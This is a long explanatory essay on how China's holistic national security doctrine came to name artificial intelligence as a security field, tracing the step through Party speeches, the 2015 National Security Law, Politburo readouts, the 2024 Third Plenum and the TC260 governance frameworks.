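# How Xi Jinping's holistic national security concept came to include artificial intelligence

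## What is the holistic national security concept, and how could it take in new fields?

The holistic national security concept (*zongti guojia anquan guan*) is the doctrine under which the Chinese Communist Party organises its national security work. Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, set it out on 15 April 2014. Under it, national security covers the economy, culture, technology, the environment and natural resources as well as military and intelligence matters, and threats from inside China count as much as threats from abroad. English writers also call it the "comprehensive", "overall" or "total" concept. It remains current. *President Xi Jinping's remarks on national security* (2026), a page from CGTN, the state broadcaster's international channel, describes it as "fundamental guidance for national security work in the new era".

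In 2014 Xi named eleven fields of national security, which did not include artificial intelligence. A government white paper in May 2025 listed twenty, including AI. The list could grow partly because of how Xi framed the concept and partly because of the 2015 law that gave it legal form.

### The speech of April 2014

Xi was speaking at the first meeting of the Central National Security Commission, the Party body that directs national security work, which he chairs. The Party leadership had decided to create it in November 2013. A study reader from Lanzhou University (兰州大学, 2025) reprints Xi's explanation from that month that China faced pressure over its sovereignty abroad and over political security and social stability at home, and that existing institutions were inadequate. *The Edge of an Abyss* (Blanchette, 2022) traces the idea for the commission to the aftermath of the Taiwan Strait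 crisis of 1995–96, which led to a coordinating group in 2000 with less political weight. Some Chinese scholars wanted the new commission to sit under the State Council, China's cabinet, but Xi made it a purely Party institution. It publishes little, and its second known meeting came only in April 2018. There are now subordinate commissions down to the county level.

The concept has a fixed order of priority. *A Holistic Approach to National Security* (Xi, 2025), the official English text of the speech, calls the people's security the "ultimate goal", political security the "fundamental task" and economic security the "foundation". The Chinese words for these roles are plainer, meaning aim, root and base. Military, cultural and public security are the means of guarantee, and China should also promote international security. Xi also called development the foundation of security and security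 a precondition for development, which matters for any technology that the state both wants to promote and fears.

The list of fields comes in a sentence about giving weight to both traditional security (territory and foreign armies) and non-traditional security (nearly everything else). It has eleven entries: politics, territory, the military, the economy, culture, society, science and technology, information, ecology, resources and nuclear matters. Secondary accounts often misreport the list. The glossary entry in the Center for Strategic Translation's *Total National Security Paradigm* quotes the sentence with only ten fields, leaving out territorial security. Sheena Chestnut Greitens, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, counts eleven but has "financial" where the official text has "resource" (Greitens (2021), in *Prepared Testimony before the Senate Armed Services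 Committee*). An earlier official translation, Xi (2021), *A Holistic View of National Security*, has all eleven, with "homeland" for "territorial". The Chinese wording in the *People's Daily* of 16 April 2014 also has all eleven, as quoted in Liu Yuejin and Song Xiyan (2018), *在总体国家安全观指导下健全国家安全体系*, an article on completing the national security system.

In Chinese the list ends with *deng*, roughly "and so on". The character can also close a complete list, but the official translators treated this list as open and wrote "such elements as". Xi's list also didn't follow a strict classification. Liu and Song point out that nuclear security is logically a sub-item of other fields, since nuclear weapons belong under military security, nuclear technology under science and technology, and nuclear materials under resources. They argue that Xi put it beside the larger fields because it matters so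 much. By the same reasoning, AI could become a field of its own even though "science and technology" and "information" already seemed to cover it.

### Why political security comes first

In 2022 the commission's office and the Party's propaganda department produced a textbook on the concept for officials. One chapter, which appears in English as the Center for Strategic Translation's *Uphold the Predominant Position of Political Security*, defines political security as protecting the Party's ruling position and the socialist system. No other field has its own chapter, not even military security. According to the textbook, the state would fall apart "like a sheet of loose sand" without political security, and hostile forces at home and abroad are working to bring this about. In its account, these forces begin with ideas, so officials must guard the internet, the schools, and religious and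 ethnic minorities most closely.

Greitens (2021) drew a broader conclusion in *Internal Security & Grand Strategy*, her testimony to a US congressional commission. She argued that when the Party speaks of national security "it means state or regime security", the security of the Party and its ability to govern. Her case rests partly on the term *guojia anquan*, "national security", which is also the "state security" in the name of the Ministry of State Security, the body that handles political policing. It also rests partly on what China's new commission has done. American analysts had expected it to resemble the US National Security Council, with its focus on foreign policy, but she told the Senate committee that most of the Chinese commission's meetings had dealt with internal matters such as Xinjiang and the effects of the pandemic on social stability.

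According to the Party, the question of whose security comes first does not arise. A study sheet from the Chinese Academy of Sciences explains that Party, people and state form a single community, and cites Xi as saying that the people's security is central and political security is its fundamental guarantee. This assumes that rulers and ruled have the same interests, and offers no rule for cases where those interests conflict. Blanchette concludes that in practice the doctrine places the Party above the well-being of the Chinese people.

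Greitens is more convincing on the ranking, since the Party's textbook supports her almost word for word. Her reading explains the full list less well, because food shortages, nuclear accidents and epidemics would endanger people under any government, and the state has practical reasons to prevent them besides its own survival. Greitens also cites Chinese sources that place the main focus of security work inside the country, while Blanchette sees a shift towards external risks, above all those that could interrupt China's rise. Both put Party rule at the core, so a chatbot that spread doubts about that rule would concern the highest-ranked field, even if it were technically reliable.

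### One Chinese word for safety and security

English has separate words for protection from accidents (safety) and protection from attackers (security). Chinese uses *anquan* for both, so translators have to choose. The official English edition of Xi's speech also contains remarks from February 2017, in which Xi moves from transport, fire prevention and hazardous chemicals to computer networks. The translators wrote "industrial safety", then "cybersecurity", then "big data safety", although the Chinese word is *anquan* each time.

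Translating *anquan* as "safety" or "security" can change what readers think an AI document is about. Many English readers associate "AI safety" with research on models that malfunction or escape human control, and "AI security" with hackers, spies and rival states. In December 2024, Chinese developers including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei signed a pledge on *rengong zhineng anquan*, which the English version rendered as "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, thought the pledge strongly resembled international thinking about catastrophic risk. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) disputes that reading, citing a Chinese standard on generative AI that ten of the seventeen signatories contributed to. The standard lists violations of "core socialist values" first among *anquan* risks.

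The standard is good evidence that political control is part of the word's meaning. It does not prove that the signatories had only political control in mind, because the standard also covers risks that foreign developers would recognise. Official usage is not fixed, either. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, found that AI safety was rising on Beijing's list of priorities but remained tied to geopolitical competition. As the name of a field of national security, *rengong zhineng anquan* still carries the senses of both safety and security, but "AI security" is the best translation because the field is listed alongside military security and food security.

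### The National Security Law of 2015

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, passed the National Security Law on 1 July 2015. A 1993 law had dealt mainly with counter-espionage, and the leadership wanted a general statute to embody the new concept. Li Shishi, who headed the legislature's drafting office, presented a first version in December 2014. The drafting record, Li (李, 2015), *关于《中华人民共和国国家安全法（草案）》的说明*, shows that the draft's specific tasks matched Xi's eleven fields one for one. Li added that the drafters had deliberately left room for later laws.

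The quotations below come from DigiChina's *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), translated by Rogier Creemers of Leiden University. The law's title can also be translated with "State" instead of "National", as CECC, a US government body, does in the English heading it gives the Chinese text, *State Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015).

Article 2 defines national security as a condition in which "the national regime, sovereignty, unity and territorial integrity", the people's welfare, sustained economic and social development and "other major State interests" are free from danger and from internal or external threat. The definition also includes the capacity to maintain that condition. The regime is listed first, which fits Greitens's argument, although the translation that Blanchette uses has the milder "state power". The phrase "other major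 State interests" leaves the definition open. Li explained that it covers non-core interests important enough to affect national security, which is close to circular and leaves the judgement to whoever applies it.

Article 3 repeats Xi's formula in the same Chinese wording. English readers may think that the order has changed, because Creemers's translation calls political security the "foundation", the word that Xi's official translators reserved for economic security.

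Two articles cover subjects close to AI. Article 24, on science and technology, commits the state to developing "indigenous, controllable" strategic technologies and to protecting technical secrets. It is meant to guard against dependence on foreigners. Article 25, on networks and information, calls for the "security and controllability" of core technologies, critical infrastructure and data. It also covers online attacks, the theft of secrets and the spread of "unlawful or harmful information", so it deals with both the reliability of a system and the content it carries. An official in 2015 could have placed AI chips under Article 24 and a model's training data or output under Article 25 without creating a new legal category.

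Within fifteen months of Xi's speech, the law listed more fields than he had. Article 32 shows how new ones were added. It commits the state to protecting Chinese activities and assets in outer space, on the international seabed and in the polar regions, none of which Xi had listed. According to Li's record, legislators and government departments argued that China had real and potential interests in these "strategic new frontiers" and faced threats there. The drafters consulted the foreign ministry, the Party's maritime rights office and outside experts, and then recommended a short article of principle in June 2015. Separate articles on finance and food had been added that April.

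Article 59 provides for national security review, in which the state can examine a transaction or product for risks. It applies to foreign investment, to "specific goods or core technologies" (the Chinese phrase is closer to "key technologies"), to online information technology products and services, and to "other major affairs and activities". A few days before the vote, the draft still referred only to technology exports. Some legislators objected that certain imports needed review too. The drafters widened the wording and described the closing phrase as a catch-all that could support reviews of other matters. An AI product could fall under several of these categories.

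Article 34 matters most for the growth of the concept. Its single sentence provides that the state "incessantly perfects the tasks of protecting national security" according to the needs of economic and social development and national development interests. "Perfects" translates *wanshan*, to improve or complete. The drafting history supports reading this to include new tasks, rather than the narrower reading that the state may only do its existing tasks better. A member of the Standing Committee had asked for a catch-all clause to suit changing conditions, and the drafters agreed and wrote this one.

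The Chinese term for artificial intelligence does not appear in the law's 84 articles. Article 34 leaves room for AI, but it contains no test for what counts as a new task, no procedure for adding one, and no duty on AI companies. Article 5 assigns strategy to the "national security leading body" of the Party centre, a role the commission fills. The Party leadership can therefore add a field without asking the legislature to amend the law. Greitens (2023), in *National Security after China's 20th Party Congress*, expected the concept to keep expanding.

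### Which texts carry most weight

A new field may appear in a speech, a Party resolution, a law or a white paper, and these differ in authority. Party doctrine, such as Xi's concept, sets the direction for the others but rarely orders anything specific. Party decisions, which the Central Committee adopts at its plenums, turn doctrine into tasks for officials. The general secretary's reports to the Party congress, delivered every five years, do the same. Greitens describes the 2022 report as codifying Xi's earlier statements "at the most authoritative level".

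Laws bind citizens and companies as well as officials. Article 77 of the National Security Law obliges them to report threats and assist the security services. But the law followed the doctrine. Li told the legislature that one purpose of the bill was to establish the concept's guiding position in legal form. White papers rank lower and create no legal duties. The government issues them to explain its policy to the public at home and abroad, and officials clear the wording with care, so an entry in one is good evidence of what the leadership has settled on.

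Some of the most important documents are secret. The Politburo, the Party's top leadership body of about two dozen people, approved a national security strategy outline in 2015 and a full strategy for 2021–2025 in November 2021. Blanchette notes that the Party has released only short official summaries of them, so outsiders have to use the texts it chooses to publish to work out when a new field was added.

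## When did AI become a named field of national security?

The Politburo named "artificial intelligence security" among the fields of national security on 18 November 2021. This is the earliest known published case of a body at that level doing so. By April 2022 AI was on an official list of twenty fields. Both happened before the US company OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. AI had been part of Chinese security policy since at least 2017, first as a technology China needed for its security and later as a source of risk within older fields.

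### AI before it had a place on the list, 2017–2020

In July 2017 the State Council issued a national development plan for AI, *新一代人工智能发展规划* (国务院, 2017). Under the plan, China was to match the world's leading level by 2020 and become a main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

In the plan, the State Council used national security mostly as a reason to develop AI quickly. It called AI a new focus of international competition and said the main developed countries saw it as a way to become more competitive and protect their national security. It argued that China had to take the initiative because its own security situation had become more complicated. It expected AI to strengthen national defence and help keep order at home. AI systems could promptly detect changes in "group cognition and psychology", which the planners considered "irreplaceable"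 for social stability.

The planners also warned that AI might change the structure of employment, upset law and social ethics, invade privacy and challenge the norms of international relations, with effects on economic security and social stability. Part five of the plan therefore ordered an "AI security supervision and evaluation system". Officials were to study AI's effects on national security and state secrets, set up a monitoring and early-warning mechanism, and supervise algorithms from design to use. Both designers and users would be accountable. The main concern was jobs in the near term and social ethics in the long term. The State Council also wanted international research on "robot alienation" (*jiqiren yihua*), an obscure phrase that may refer to machines that stop serving human purposes. By 2025 China was to have an initial capacity to assess and control AI security.

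So the government was already using the term *rengong zhineng anquan* in 2017. But the plan's paragraph on guiding ideology does not mention the holistic concept, and the planners did not describe AI as a field of national security. They were writing science and industrial policy, and they treated security partly as a goal and partly as a condition of growth.

Xi addressed the subject at a Politburo study session on AI on 31 October 2018. According to the official readout, he called AI a strategic technology and told members to assess and prevent its potential risks, protect the people's interests and national security, and keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". Those three adjectives come from the 2017 plan, and the session gave them Xi's authority but added little new substance.

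Xi was more specific on 21 January 2019, in a speech to provincial and ministerial leaders about major risks. He covered seven areas, from politics and ideology to the Party's own organisation, and raised AI under science and technology. He asked for an early-warning and monitoring system for technology security, and for faster legislation on AI, gene editing, medical diagnosis, self-driving vehicles, drones and service robots. He listed AI first among these technologies but still treated it as a topic within an existing field.

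Xi moved faster on biosecurity than on AI, ordering officials in early 2020, as Covid-19 spread, to bring it into the national security system. An October 2020 review of Xi's collected remarks on risk quotes that order and gives biosecurity its own paragraph. China University of Mining and Technology (中国矿业大学, 2022) reprinted the review in *理论学习资料汇编*, a set of study materials for staff. The review's paragraph on technology security concerns dependence on foreigners for core technologies, above all chips, and does not mention AI. No comparable public order from Xi to add AI is known from these years.

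AI's position was unsettled in the education ministry's guideline of the same year. Ministry of Education (教育部, 2020), *大中小学国家安全教育指导纲要*, sets out what schools and universities should teach about national security. Its main text lists sixteen fields, and AI is not among them. Twelve are established fields, and the other four (space, the deep sea, the polar regions and biology) are described as "continually expanding" emerging fields. The appendix, however, already calls AI a security field in a military context. Under threats to military security, it says university students should learn that the struggle in "new security fields" such as space, cyberspace and AI is growing sharper and more complex.

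### Two Party texts in November 2021

On 11 November 2021 the Central Committee adopted a resolution on the Party's history, only the third of its kind since 1921. The resolution lists sixteen fields that the holistic concept covers, "among others", but AI is not one of the sixteen. The listed fields are political, military, territorial, economic, cultural, social, technological, cyber, ecological, resource, nuclear, overseas-interest, space, deep-sea, polar and biological security.

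A week later the Politburo met to review the National Security Strategy for 2021–2025. The Xinhua readout, *中共中央政治局召开会议* (新华社, 2021), calls for faster improvement in the capacity to govern "biosecurity, cybersecurity, data security, artificial intelligence security and other fields". Official lists of national security fields use the same Chinese word for "fields", *lingyu*.

Two English versions of the readout differ from the Chinese. The readout lists priority fields for security work: politics, the economy, society, science and technology, and emerging fields (*xinxing lingyu*). Neican's *Politburo meeting* (2021), from a newsletter on Chinese policy, translates the last of these as "non-traditional security", a different and far wider category for which the readout has a separate term. Xu's *Party pledges to safeguard key interests* (2021), a report for the state newspaper *China Daily*,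 correctly has "emerging areas". But it splits the later sentence on biosecurity, the internet, data and AI in two, so that China is to improve its governance of biosecurity and "ensure" the security of the other three. In the Chinese, the Politburo asked for better governance of all four. Governance means rules and supervision, so the emphasis is on the state's ability to regulate AI as well as on protecting AI systems from attack.

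The Central Committee omitted AI from its resolution, but the Politburo named it in the strategy seven days later. The documents' different purposes explain this better than a change of mind within the week, which is very unlikely. The resolution reviewed the Party's record, and its drafters were probably repeating a settled formula, since its sixteen fields are the same sixteen that the education ministry had listed in 2020. The strategy was a plan for the years to 2025.

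The Politburo's wording suggests that it saw AI security as a field of its own. It listed AI security alongside biosecurity and cybersecurity, which were both on the list of sixteen, and called them all fields. It may still have meant only that AI needed better governance, in which case there is no conflict to explain. AI was also still new by comparison. China had a cybersecurity law from 2017 and biosecurity and data security laws that took effect in 2021, but no statute on AI.

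If the unpublished strategy lists the fields of national security, that list may have formally added AI, in which case the Politburo would have approved the addition on or before 18 November.

### The list of twenty, April 2022

The full list appeared in print five months later, in an article by Chen Wenqing for *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal (reprinted by China University of Mining and Technology). Chen was then minister of state security and the deputy head who ran the daily work of the Central National Security Commission's office. He named twenty fields that the concept covers, "among many other fields": politics, the military, territory, the economy, finance, culture, society, science and technology, cyberspace, food, ecology, resources, nuclear matters, overseas interests, space, the deep sea, the polar regions, biology, AI and data. He added that the range would go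 on changing as society developed.

Chen's list adds four fields to those in the historical resolution: finance, food, AI and data. Finance and food were hardly new, since the 2015 law already had a separate article on each. All four subjects also appear in Xinhua's readout of November 2021, in which the Politburo called for secure food supplies, defences against systemic financial risk, and better governance of data and AI. The strategy for 2021–2025 is therefore a plausible source of the longer list, although the match is loose. The same readout mentions energy, minerals and key infrastructure, none of which became a separate field in Chen's article.

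Chen also reviewed China's national security work since the 18th Party Congress of 2012, and claimed that security capabilities had grown steadily in "emerging fields" such as cyberspace, data, AI, biology, space, the deep sea and the polar regions. AI, which was in the military appendix in 2020, is now in the official group. The article is by one official and is not a Party decision. But few people were better placed to know what the commission counted as a field, and a serving minister writing in *Qiushi* is unlikely to have departed from agreed language.

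Chen was introducing the *Study Outline*, the official textbook on the concept, which came out the same month. Its nine chapters follow ten requirements that Xi had set out at a Politburo study session, according to a commentary translated by CSIS, a US think tank. The seventh chapter covers the separate fields. Its section on technology, translated by the Center for Strategic Translation as *Safeguard Technological Security* (2025), lists AI first among the frontiers where China should seek an early lead, before quantum information and integrated circuits. *Safeguard Technological Security* warns that new technologies are double-edged, because some people can use them against the public interest. It calls for an early-warning system and for legislation on AI, gene editing, medical diagnosis and other areas, in words that repeat Xi's speech of January 2019.

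In the same month, the commission's office treated AI both as a topic under technology security and as a field of its own. These classifications were compatible because the fields had never been exclusive. Nuclear security, for example, had overlapped with other fields since 2014. The separate entry for AI made it easier to assign AI work outside technology policy, such as supervising what AI services produce, though Chen gave no reason for the entry.

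### Later counts that disagree

An article by Cao Shiquan in the *People's Daily* of 5 August 2022 is sometimes cited for the list of twenty. Chen's article appeared almost four months earlier, so Cao's was not the first to list AI.

Some foreign observers did not notice the longer list. In September 2022 the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a German think tank, published a study of the concept. According to The New York Sun's *Xi Tightens Grip on Chinese in Name of ‘Comprehensive National Security’*, the institute found that Xi had added five areas to the original eleven, including cybersecurity, maritime security and overseas interests. The total of sixteen matches the historical resolution, but a list of twenty had been in print since April.

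Such totals also depend on whether cybersecurity counts as a new field. Xi's 2014 speech listed "information" security, and later lists have "cyber" security instead. The Ministry of Education described information security as one part of cybersecurity, which suggests that officials widened and renamed an existing field.

Xi's report to the 20th Party Congress in October 2022 is the most awkward case for anyone who relies on lists of security fields, because its main list omits AI. The report had a whole section on national security, and MERICS's *Key takeaways from Xi's report to the party congress* counts 27 uses of the term "national security", up from 18 in 2017 and four in Hu Jintao's 2012 report. In the main list, Xi called for stronger protection of the economy, major infrastructure, finance, cyberspace, data, biology, resources, nuclear matters, space and the sea. He mentioned AI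 elsewhere, as one of several new engines of growth.

AI's absence from the sentence in the congress report probably does not mean that the leadership had excluded it. The sentence also leaves out military, cultural and food security, which nobody thinks had stopped mattering. Exclusion would mean that the leadership made AI a field in April, removed it in October and took it up again the following May, and nothing else points to such a reversal.

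### The commission meeting of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 Xi chaired the first meeting of the Central National Security Commission since the congress. He told members to prepare for worst-case and extreme scenarios, and they approved documents on risk monitoring and on security education. According to the official readout, the meeting also called for protecting political security and improving the security governance of "network data" and AI. The Chinese phrase has no punctuation between the words for network, data and AI, so it could equally mean networks, data and AI.

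By then ChatGPT had been public for six months, and the Chinese search company Baidu had launched its own chatbot in March. On 11 April China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, had published draft rules for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. On 28 April the Politburo had asked officials to give weight to developing "general artificial intelligence" and to guard against its risks. When the commission took up AI in May, it was dealing with products that many people could use and that could answer political questions.

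The table sets out the main texts in order.

| Date | Document | Issuing body or author | Number of fields | Is AI named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2014 | Speech on the holistic concept | Xi, at the commission | 11 | No |
| July 2017 | AI development plan | State Council | No list | Yes, as a technology that affects national security |
| October 2018 | Readout of AI study session | Politburo | No list | Yes, as a technology with security risks |
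| January 2019 | Speech on major risks | Xi | 7 areas of risk | Yes, under science and technology |
| 2020 | Guideline on security education | Ministry of Education | 16 | Only in the appendix, under military security |
| 11 November 2021 | Historical resolution | Central Committee | 16 | No |
| 18 November 2021 | Readout on the 2021–2025 strategy | Politburo | No full list | Yes, as "AI security" |
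| April 2022 | *Qiushi* article | Chen Wenqing | 20 | Yes, as a field |
| April 2022 | *Study Outline*, technology section | Propaganda department and commission's office | No full list | Yes, under technology security |
| October 2022 | Report to the 20th Party Congress | Xi | 10 in the main sentence | Not as a field of security |
| May 2023 | Readout of commission meeting | Central National Security Commission | No full list | Yes, with network data |

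Nearly all these lists end in *deng* ("etc.") or a similar phrase, so a field's absence from one proves little. When a list does include a field, it shows that officials had adopted the category by that date, though they may have done so earlier in documents that remain secret. They therefore adopted AI no later than April 2022, and probably no later than November 2021. It is unclear how much earlier they could have done so, but the education ministry's sixteen fields suggest that AI did not yet have a settled place in 2020.

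### Did generative AI cause the change?

AI may have become a named field gradually, growing out of technology security and cybersecurity, or the Chinese leadership may have added it in reaction to generative AI. The dates rule out the simplest version of the second explanation, because the Politburo named AI security a year before ChatGPT was released and Chen's list appeared seven months before the release.

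Chinese officials surely knew of large models that came before ChatGPT, including OpenAI's language model GPT-3, presented in 2020, and one from a Beijing institute, presented in June 2021. These could have influenced the decision to name AI as a field of national security, but neither the Politburo's readout nor Chen's article mentions language models or machine-written text. The *Study Outline* groups AI with the technologies from Xi's 2019 speech, such as drones and service robots. Chinese regulators were also working on synthetic media before the chatbot boom. Their rules on "deep synthesis", which cover deepfakes and other generated content, are dated 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release.

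The gradual account fits better, although the education ministry's appendix shows a military root alongside those in technology and cyber security. Chinese security scholars added another argument. According to the commentary translated by CSIS, the Party's propaganda department approved a research centre for the holistic concept in April 2021, with its secretariat at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations. In a text issued that year, the centre listed AI with the internet, space, the deep sea and the polar regions among "new frontiers" where threats were likely to emerge. It reasoned that these frontiers lack clear geographical borders and so do not fit older ideas of sovereignty. This reasoning has little to do with any particular AI product and extends to AI the argument about "strategic new frontiers" behind Article 32 of the 2015 law.

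ChatGPT probably made the leadership treat AI security as more urgent, but the leadership had already named it as a field of national security. The draft rules of April 2023 addressed generative AI directly, and within weeks AI was on the agenda of the Party's highest security body. Even so, the commission's instruction of May 2023 is very close to the Politburo's of November 2021. Both bodies called for better governance of the security of networks, data and AI, and the main difference is that the commission left out biosecurity.

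## What did the Third Plenum of July 2024 order on AI, and what has been built since?

In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee ordered the state to establish an AI safety supervision system. The Central National Security Commission had asked for better governance of AI in May 2023, but its published readout did not specify what officials should build. Since the order, officials have written AI into an emergency plan, a series of standards and a major law. But the strictest rules for AI companies are older than the order and mainly concern content.

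A plenum is a full meeting of the Central Committee, and the third plenum of each five-year term usually sets the direction of economic and social policy. The 2024 plenum adopted its decision on 18 July, and the Party published it three days later, according to NPC Observer's *The NPC and the 2024 Third Plenum Decision* (2024). Like other Party decisions, it sets tasks for officials but is not itself a law. In the talk *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, ranked plenum documents among the most authoritative signs of what the leadership thinks.

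### The clause and its neighbours

The clause reads *建立人工智能安全监管制度* (*jianli rengong zhineng anquan jianguan zhidu*), "establish an AI safety supervision system". The official English version, CPC Central Committee's *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2024), reads "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous year, notes that translators of some earlier documents had chosen "security". *Anquan* means both, so the English word shows little more than how the Party wanted to present the clause abroad. *Zhidu* can mean a set of rules as well as an institution, so the order does not necessarily require a new agency.

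The clause on AI is in the part of the decision on modernising the national security system. China Daily (2024) prints the relevant items in English. Item 50 covers national security work in general, and item 51 covers "public security governance", beginning with the response to major public emergencies. According to Sheehan, item 51 continues with disaster prevention and relief, food and drug safety, and monitoring and early warning for biological risks. It then calls for a stronger cybersecurity system and, immediately afterwards, for the supervision of AI.

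In a separate clause of the decision, on online content, the Central Committee called for better mechanisms for developing and managing generative AI. China Media Project (2024) treated the supervision system as a means to that end, but the two clauses are in different parts of the document. Sheehan thought the Central Committee meant the supervision clause to address large threats to public safety, comparable to natural disasters, industrial accidents or epidemics. He was confident that the clause does not refer to what generative AI produces.

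The placement of the AI clause supports most of Sheehan's reading, because the Committee had another passage it could have used if it had wanted only to police what chatbots tell people about politics. But item 51 names AI without describing what might go wrong. Its list could cover a model that escapes human control, a model that helps someone make a pathogen, or faulty software in a power station. The placement also does not entirely rule out a concern with content. The adjacent clause is on cybersecurity, which in Chinese law has long included harmful information, as Article 25 of the 2015 National Security Law shows. Sheehan is probably right about the clause's main subject, but he is more certain than its placement justifies.

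### How the Party explained it, and how outsiders took it

The fullest official explanation is in a Party study guide, which CSIS has translated in part as *100 Questions for Study and Guidance*. Two publishing houses compiled it, one under the Party's propaganda department and the other under its organisation department. The answer to question 97 describes AI security as an important part of the many fields under the holistic concept, which ties the clause to Xi's doctrine. The answer to question 95 contradicts this by listing sixteen fields without AI. The same sixteen appear in the historical resolution of 2021, so the list seems to have been copied from an older formula.

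There are three stated reasons for supervising AI. The technology is advancing quickly, with large models and generative AI as the latest milestone. China should avoid the familiar mistake of "development first, governance later". It also wants to help lead the making of global rules, now that the United States, the European Union and Britain have already acted.

The official explainer lists dangers, from changes in employment to challenges to international norms, that repeat the State Council's 2017 AI plan almost word for word. Sheehan noted that it did not mention the extreme risks common in Western debate. It also warns of security risks that are hard to foresee, but does not say what these might be. A follow-up article in the *People's Daily* came closer to foreign discussions of AI safety. According to Sheehan, it stressed the potential risks of large models and called for research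 into "frontier safety technology".

Western readers disagreed about how much to infer from the plenum. The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024) called it Xi's "clearest signal yet" that he took seriously the people who think AI could destroy humanity. It quoted an instruction for China to "abandon uninhibited growth that comes at the cost of sacrificing safety" from a study guide that Xi "is said to have personally edited". The quotation closely matches question 97, and if it is the same passage, "uninhibited" is too strong. The Chinese term, *cufang zengzhang*, usually means "extensive growth", which comes from using more resources instead of using them better. Chinese economic planners have criticised that kind of growth for decades, and rejecting it is compatible with wanting AI to develop fast.

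The Economist also reported that the plenum called for monitoring AI safety "for the first time". That may be true of plenum decisions, but the State Council's 2017 plan contained a similar order. The article is more persuasive on the disagreements inside the government. It reports that the industry ministry told researchers to test models for threats to humans, the science ministry and economic planners wanted faster development, and security officials mostly saw falling behind the United States as the greater danger.

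Concordia AI was more careful, concluding that the plenum had made AI safety a matter of both national security and public safety. It expected that the government would certainly carry out the order, though it was still unclear how. Six months after the plenum, Chinese scholars were also still working out what the order meant. In January 2025, *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China* (Zhang and Li, 2025) proposed a design in which the state would lead and market and community bodies would help. Zhang and Li both work at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body.

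### Emergency planning and Xi's two study sessions

Item 51 had called for better emergency command under an "overall safety and emergency response framework". The same phrase appears in the national emergency response plan, which Zhengzhou Daily (2025) printed on 26 February 2025. The plan invokes the holistic national security concept and governs how the Party centre and the State Council respond to the most serious emergencies. It sorts emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and social security incidents, the last of which include terrorism and financial shocks.

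The plan has no separate class for AI, although Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) discusses AI's place in it. The plan counts network, data and information security incidents as accidents, along with industrial and nuclear ones, and a serious AI failure would most naturally go there too. It requires unified command and makes each level of government responsible for its own area, but these duties apply to officials, not AI developers.

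On 28 February Xi led a Politburo study session on public order and safety. According to the readout, translated by CSIS as *Xi Jinping Emphasizes Unwavering Implementation of the Holistic Approach to National Security*, he put political security first, including the security of the regime and of ideology. In a separate sentence he asked for a better public security system, with more work on disaster prevention, workplace safety, food and drugs, cybersecurity and AI. He also wanted officials to prevent accidents instead of reacting to them. The readout supports Sheehan's reading of the plenum better than the plenum text does, because Xi dealt with ideology and AI separately.

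On 25 April 2025, the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018, covering the technology's "development and supervision". Xinhua's readout, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), emphasises development in its title, which mentions self-reliance and practical applications. But Xi also called for new laws and regulations. He described the risks as "unprecedented" and suggested systems for "technology monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response", in the translation used by the newsletter ChinaTalk.

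ChinaTalk rightly considers this much more specific than the plenum's clause. It adds less to the State Council's 2017 plan, which already ordered monitoring and early warning. The new element is emergency response, which implies that prevention will sometimes fail.

ChinaTalk also found the wording close to documents that the new China AI Safety and Development Association had circulated at the AI summit in Paris that February. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) is about this association. Leading Chinese institutions launched it as a counterpart to the government institutes that test advanced models in Britain and the United States. In August 2024 Sheehan had said that creating such an institute would be a strong signal of official concern. The association serves as a point of contact for foreign institutes, but it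 is not a regulator.

### Frameworks and standards

The Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, has done much of the detailed work. Its head, Zhuang Rongwen, discussed the plenum in an interview on 12 August 2024. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* reports that he promised standards for safety testing and emergency response, and measures against fake information, intellectual property violations and leaks of personal information. These harms are more everyday than the disasters and biological threats in item 51.

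In September 2024 TC260, a standards committee under the regulator, published the first *AI Safety Governance Framework* (v1.0). It divides risks into those inherent in AI, such as models whose reasoning nobody can trace, and those that arise from its use, such as crime, then lists technical and administrative countermeasures. Under the English text, developers, service providers and users share responsibility, and government oversight works alongside industry self-regulation and public scrutiny. China Media Project described the document as "more a roadmap" than binding law, "or even a wishlist". Some of the advice is optimistic, such as the suggestion that members of the public read service agreements carefully before using a product.

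TC260 issued version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. The new version introduced five levels of risk, from "low" to "extremely serious", according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a note from SESEC, a European standards project in China. A system's level depends on where people use it, how capable it is and how widely it operates. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern in version 2.0 about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control. By September 2026 TC260 had produced version 3.0, which is listed among the briefs on Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

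These revisions have partly taken the place of regulation. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the regulator, after its rules on generative AI, did not rush to issue new binding ones and instead kept its influence through the framework. At least one set of binding rules has followed, on labelling AI-generated content. The regulator circulated a draft in September 2024, and the rules took effect a year later.

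TC260 also partly addressed Xi's request for emergency response by publishing a practice guide for security incidents in generative AI services on 22 September 2025. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) counts ten categories of incident, including content breaches, data leaks and cyberattacks. Companies are to grade each incident by factors such as the importance of the service and the size of the business losses. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* groups the incidents into three types, starting with harmful and illegal content. The guide offers more guidance on chatbots that produce banned text than on chatbots that their operators cannot shut down. Concordia found no explicit treatment of the most extreme risks, but thought that the channels of communication could later be used for those too.

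### The Cybersecurity Law, the missing AI law and the five-year plan

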